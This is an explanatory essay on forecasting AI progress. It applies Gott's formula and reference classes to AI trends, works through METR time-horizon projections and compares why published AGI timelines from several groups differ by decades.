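Scott Alexander illustrates the reasoning with geysers in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. If a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86 percent chance that it will erupt in the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

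Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it ends within another two years is then 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22 percent. But a trend can also end by getting steeper, so the chance of a slowdown in that time is lower.

### Which trend, and since when?

The answer depends heavily on which trend the forecaster has in mind. The table uses each trend's age at the end of 2026.

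| Trend | Start | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in AI training compute | 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Exponential growth in time horizons | 2019 | 8 years | 20% |
| Faster growth in time horizons | 2024 | 3 years | 40% |
| Anthropic's faster pace | October 2025 | 14 months | 63% |

Alexander's 22 percent is the chance that rapid progress of any kind will end. People who expect AI to return to its earlier pace mean that the faster growth since 2024 will end, and the chance of that happening within two years is nearly twice as high.

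Gott's formula also assumes that we look at the trend at a random moment. It fails at a wedding, which isn't a random moment in a marriage. Ten minutes after the vows, the formula would give the marriage an even chance of ending in the next ten minutes. The moments when people ask whether AI is slowing aren't random either, because they usually come just after a disappointing release or a sudden jump.

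The most serious objection to Gott's formula is that it leaves out what people know about the process. It gives an 80-year-old an even chance of reaching 160. Under the formula, a trend becomes less likely to end in the coming year as it gets older, but a trend that is using up something limited becomes more likely to end. The leading AI companies, for example, can't keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips for long. But companies are already building the data centres that will add computing power in 2027, which makes a sudden stop next year less likely than the trend's age alone would suggest.

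Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better, but he points out that even specialists can't explain why scaling laws work or predict how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages.

### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster who knows a little more can compare AI with a group of similar cases, called a reference class. The choice of reference class often determines the forecast.

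More than 100 experts helped to prepare the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It describes four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, and gives a historical precedent for each.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for structured work on a computer | Discovery of antibiotics |
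| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing |

A forecaster who already favours one of these outcomes can easily find a respectable precedent for it, and some of the precedents also fit a different outcome. Sequencing costs fell more slowly after their burst than before it, so sequencing is also a precedent for a slowdown. Moore's law serves here as a precedent for continued progress, but almost everyone would call it a dramatic slowdown if time horizons doubled only every two years.

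A precedent is more useful if progress slowed for reasons that could also apply to AI. Antibiotic discovery slowed because researchers had used up the easy finds from existing methods, which resembles Ord's argument that the easy gains from reinforcement learning are running out. Passenger aircraft are a weaker comparison unless buyers stop wanting better AI or it becomes too expensive to build.

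The closest reference class is AI's own past, but it contains only one well-documented change of pace. A forecaster can use several classes and give each some weight, preferably before working out the forecast each one implies.

### Who has the burden of proof?

Alexander puts the burden on people who predict a plateau, who must either explain what will cause it or accept Lindy's law.

That is a reasonable demand, but it applies equally to people who extend the trend line. Gott's formula gives a three-year-old trend only an even chance of lasting three more years. Anyone confident that time horizons will keep growing at their present pace through 2029 therefore needs more evidence than the trend's age, and should be able to explain where the computing power will come from or why progress won't need it.

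A weak argument for a slowdown doesn't show that growth will continue, nor does a flaw in METR's chart show that progress will slow. In a court, one side wins if the other fails to prove its case, but forecasting has no such default because the probabilities of all the outcomes have to add up to 100 percent.

*METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) gives a well-specified forecast of a slowdown. It reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reason, like Ord's, is that reinforcement learning will by then take up too much of companies' compute spending to keep growing so fast.

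METR's November estimate was still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown doesn't seem to have begun, but the forecast covers another year. The same post gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A forecaster can therefore expect both a slowdown and very capable AI soon.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

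In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolating a trend line works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all, where it usually makes progress look too slow. For example, if every model scores close to zero on a test, a straight line through the scores may not reach the maximum score for a century.

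Erdil gives several examples. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human ability over the previous 20 years. At the pace they reported, human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, which became some of the most important uses of AI within a decade.

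For such tasks, Erdil suggests starting from the human brain, which shows that a solution exists. He estimates that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or roughly 10^24 in total by age 30. AI companies already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, so they lack only an equally good learning algorithm.

Erdil assumes that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find the brain's algorithm, and that AI developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far. He treats every power of ten between those figures as equally likely to be the amount needed. If total use grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 to 19 remaining powers of ten, which gives a chance of up to 20 percent that developers reach the needed amount by then. He halves this to 10 percent in case the model is wrong, but argues that the real chance is higher because developers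 can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Erdil's examples are good evidence that extrapolation misses new abilities, but they don't show that estimates based on the brain get the dates right. His 10 percent estimate depends heavily on spreading probability evenly across powers of ten, and he has little evidence for doing so.

Models now succeed at week-long programming tasks about half the time, but METR's staff found none of the AI tests designed by models useful. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. A forecaster therefore can't use a rising time horizon to predict when AI will become good at choosing research directions. That ability could arrive suddenly or long after the programming skills.

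### A three-year forecast

METR's task set is the kind of measure that extrapolation should work for. In November 2026, the time horizon was about one working week and was doubling every 3.6 months. The table projects the time horizon three years ahead under four assumptions, counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| What happens to the pace | Doublings | Growth | Time horizon in late 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
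| Stays at 3.6 months per doubling | 10 | 1,024-fold | 20 working years |
| Half of the excess over the seven-month trend fades each year | 6.6 | 94-fold | 1.9 working years |
| Returns to the seven-month trend at once | 5.1 | 35-fold | 8.5 working months |
| Falls to the speed of Moore's law at once | 1.5 | 2.8-fold | Just under 3 weeks |

The second row uses the growth-rate model with f = 0.5. A doubling every 3.6 months is 3.33 doublings a year, and a doubling every seven months is 1.71, so the excess is 1.62. It shrinks to 0.81 in the first year, 0.40 in the second and 0.20 in the third. Adding these to three years at 1.71 gives about 6.6 doublings.

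If AI progress returned immediately to the seven-month trend, the time horizon in late 2029 would be 29 times shorter than at the present pace. But forecasters who agree that AI will return to its historical trend can differ by even more. Some might mean METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, which would give 330-fold growth by then, while others might mean Moore's law, which would give 2.8-fold growth, or 117 times less. The choice of historical trend therefore matters at least as much as whether progress returns to one.

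The starting level matters too. Naam used OpenAI's internal work to derive a time horizon of about 12 minutes at 80 percent success. Even 1,024-fold growth from there would bring AI only to tasks that take people about five working weeks. Naam also thinks growth on such work has been slower, in which case AI wouldn't get that far.

### Combining the possibilities

A forecaster might give the four paths probabilities of 35, 35, 20 and 10 percent, in the order of the table. Gott's formula would give the present pace an even chance of lasting three years, and the first probability is somewhat lower because compute growth is expected to slow. The other three are rough judgements.

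The median forecast is 94-fold growth, because neither the faster path nor the two slower ones together have a probability above 50 percent. The mean is

0.35 × 1,024 + 0.35 × 94 + 0.20 × 35 + 0.10 × 2.8 ≈ 400

which is more than four times the median. About 90 percent of the mean comes from the fastest path, although the forecaster thinks that path will probably not happen.

Adding a chance of acceleration widens the gap between the median and mean forecasts. Suppose the forecaster moves 10 of the 35 percentage points assigned to the steady pace to a path on which each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last. Time horizons on that path would grow about 12,000-fold in three years. The median forecast would still be 94-fold, but the mean would rise to nearly 1,500-fold. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into the three years,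 and the mean would be infinite. The mean can therefore depend mostly on the most extreme path the forecaster includes.

Averaging dates has the opposite problem. On the original four paths, the time horizon reaches one working year after 20 months, 30 months, 40 months and 11 years. The median is 30 months, but the slowest path raises the mean to 39. The same beliefs can sound bold or cautious depending on whether the forecaster averages levels or dates.

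A median is less easily distorted than a mean, but it doesn't show unlikely outcomes that may matter a great deal. A government preparing for very capable AI needs to know that the forecaster gives the fastest path a 35 percent chance, which neither the median nor the mean shows.

### Why published forecasts are decades apart

The AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates. Every contributor to its November 2026 update expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would also beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

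Lifland and colleagues reached these dates with several methods. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's findings about Anthropic, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Most of the results fall in 2027, but the methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be.

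The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration, but it does assume that Anthropic's faster pace, only 14 months old, will last about another year. By Gott's formula, the chance of that is 54 percent. METR's findings also differed sharply from the full model's forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as those findings implied. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the difference but reached no firm conclusion.

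Their earlier updates show how much such dates depend on assumptions about the trend. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he assumed a shorter doubling time for the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows how long a time horizon automated coding requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that people who disagree about whether the trend is accelerating can reach vastly different dates.

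The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects far slower progress. In results published in June 2026, its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Because these dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, the experts' answers together imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050.

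Differing definitions don't explain the gap between the two forecasts. The panel's AGI has to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's final milestone is harder, because it requires AI to beat top experts, yet the project expects it much sooner. The gap of more than 20 years is also too large to be explained by the few months of news that followed the panel's answers, including METR's study of Anthropic.

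The panel's shorter-range forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2026, but did not expect eight hours until 2030. That is about 1.2 doublings in three to four years, slower than Moore's law. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps few individual experts expected such a slow pace. Still, the panel's combined answers imply something similar to the bottom row of the three-year forecast, which may seem absurd to some readers.

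Bengio and colleagues call all four of their scenarios plausible but don't assign them probabilities. In the scenario where progress slows, researchers using existing methods struggle to make AI creative or able to keep learning after training. Investors then see lower returns and invest less, which slows progress further.

Since the scenarios came out in February 2026, AI has progressed faster in programming than the slower ones projected. Going from week-long to month-long tasks takes about two doublings, so even if the time horizon doubled every seven months, as it used to, it would reach a month in early 2028. But the scenarios cover professional work in general and require AI to succeed more than half the time. AI could keep improving at programming while remaining only a useful assistant in many other jobs.

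Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot survey on whether two years within the next few could bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20 percent, and superforecasters gave it 8 percent.

Other writers fall between the AI Futures Project and the panel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in acceleration can shift the dates a lot, and thinks plans should work whether or not the decisive events come in 2027.

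Forecasters' views also tend to follow recent events. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a group of well-known forecasters and finds that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were responding to the same news, so the shared change of direction isn't necessarily a mistake, but ten people revising their dates together provide much less evidence than ten independent studies.

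Some of the disagreement is about what automating AI research would lead to, not about the trend line. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's study of Anthropic is evidence about automating AI research, but doesn't show that an automated researcher would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every field. Building such AI might require data that companies can gather only slowly. Someone who expects that kind of delay can accept METR's findings and still think 2050 is a reasonable date for AGI.
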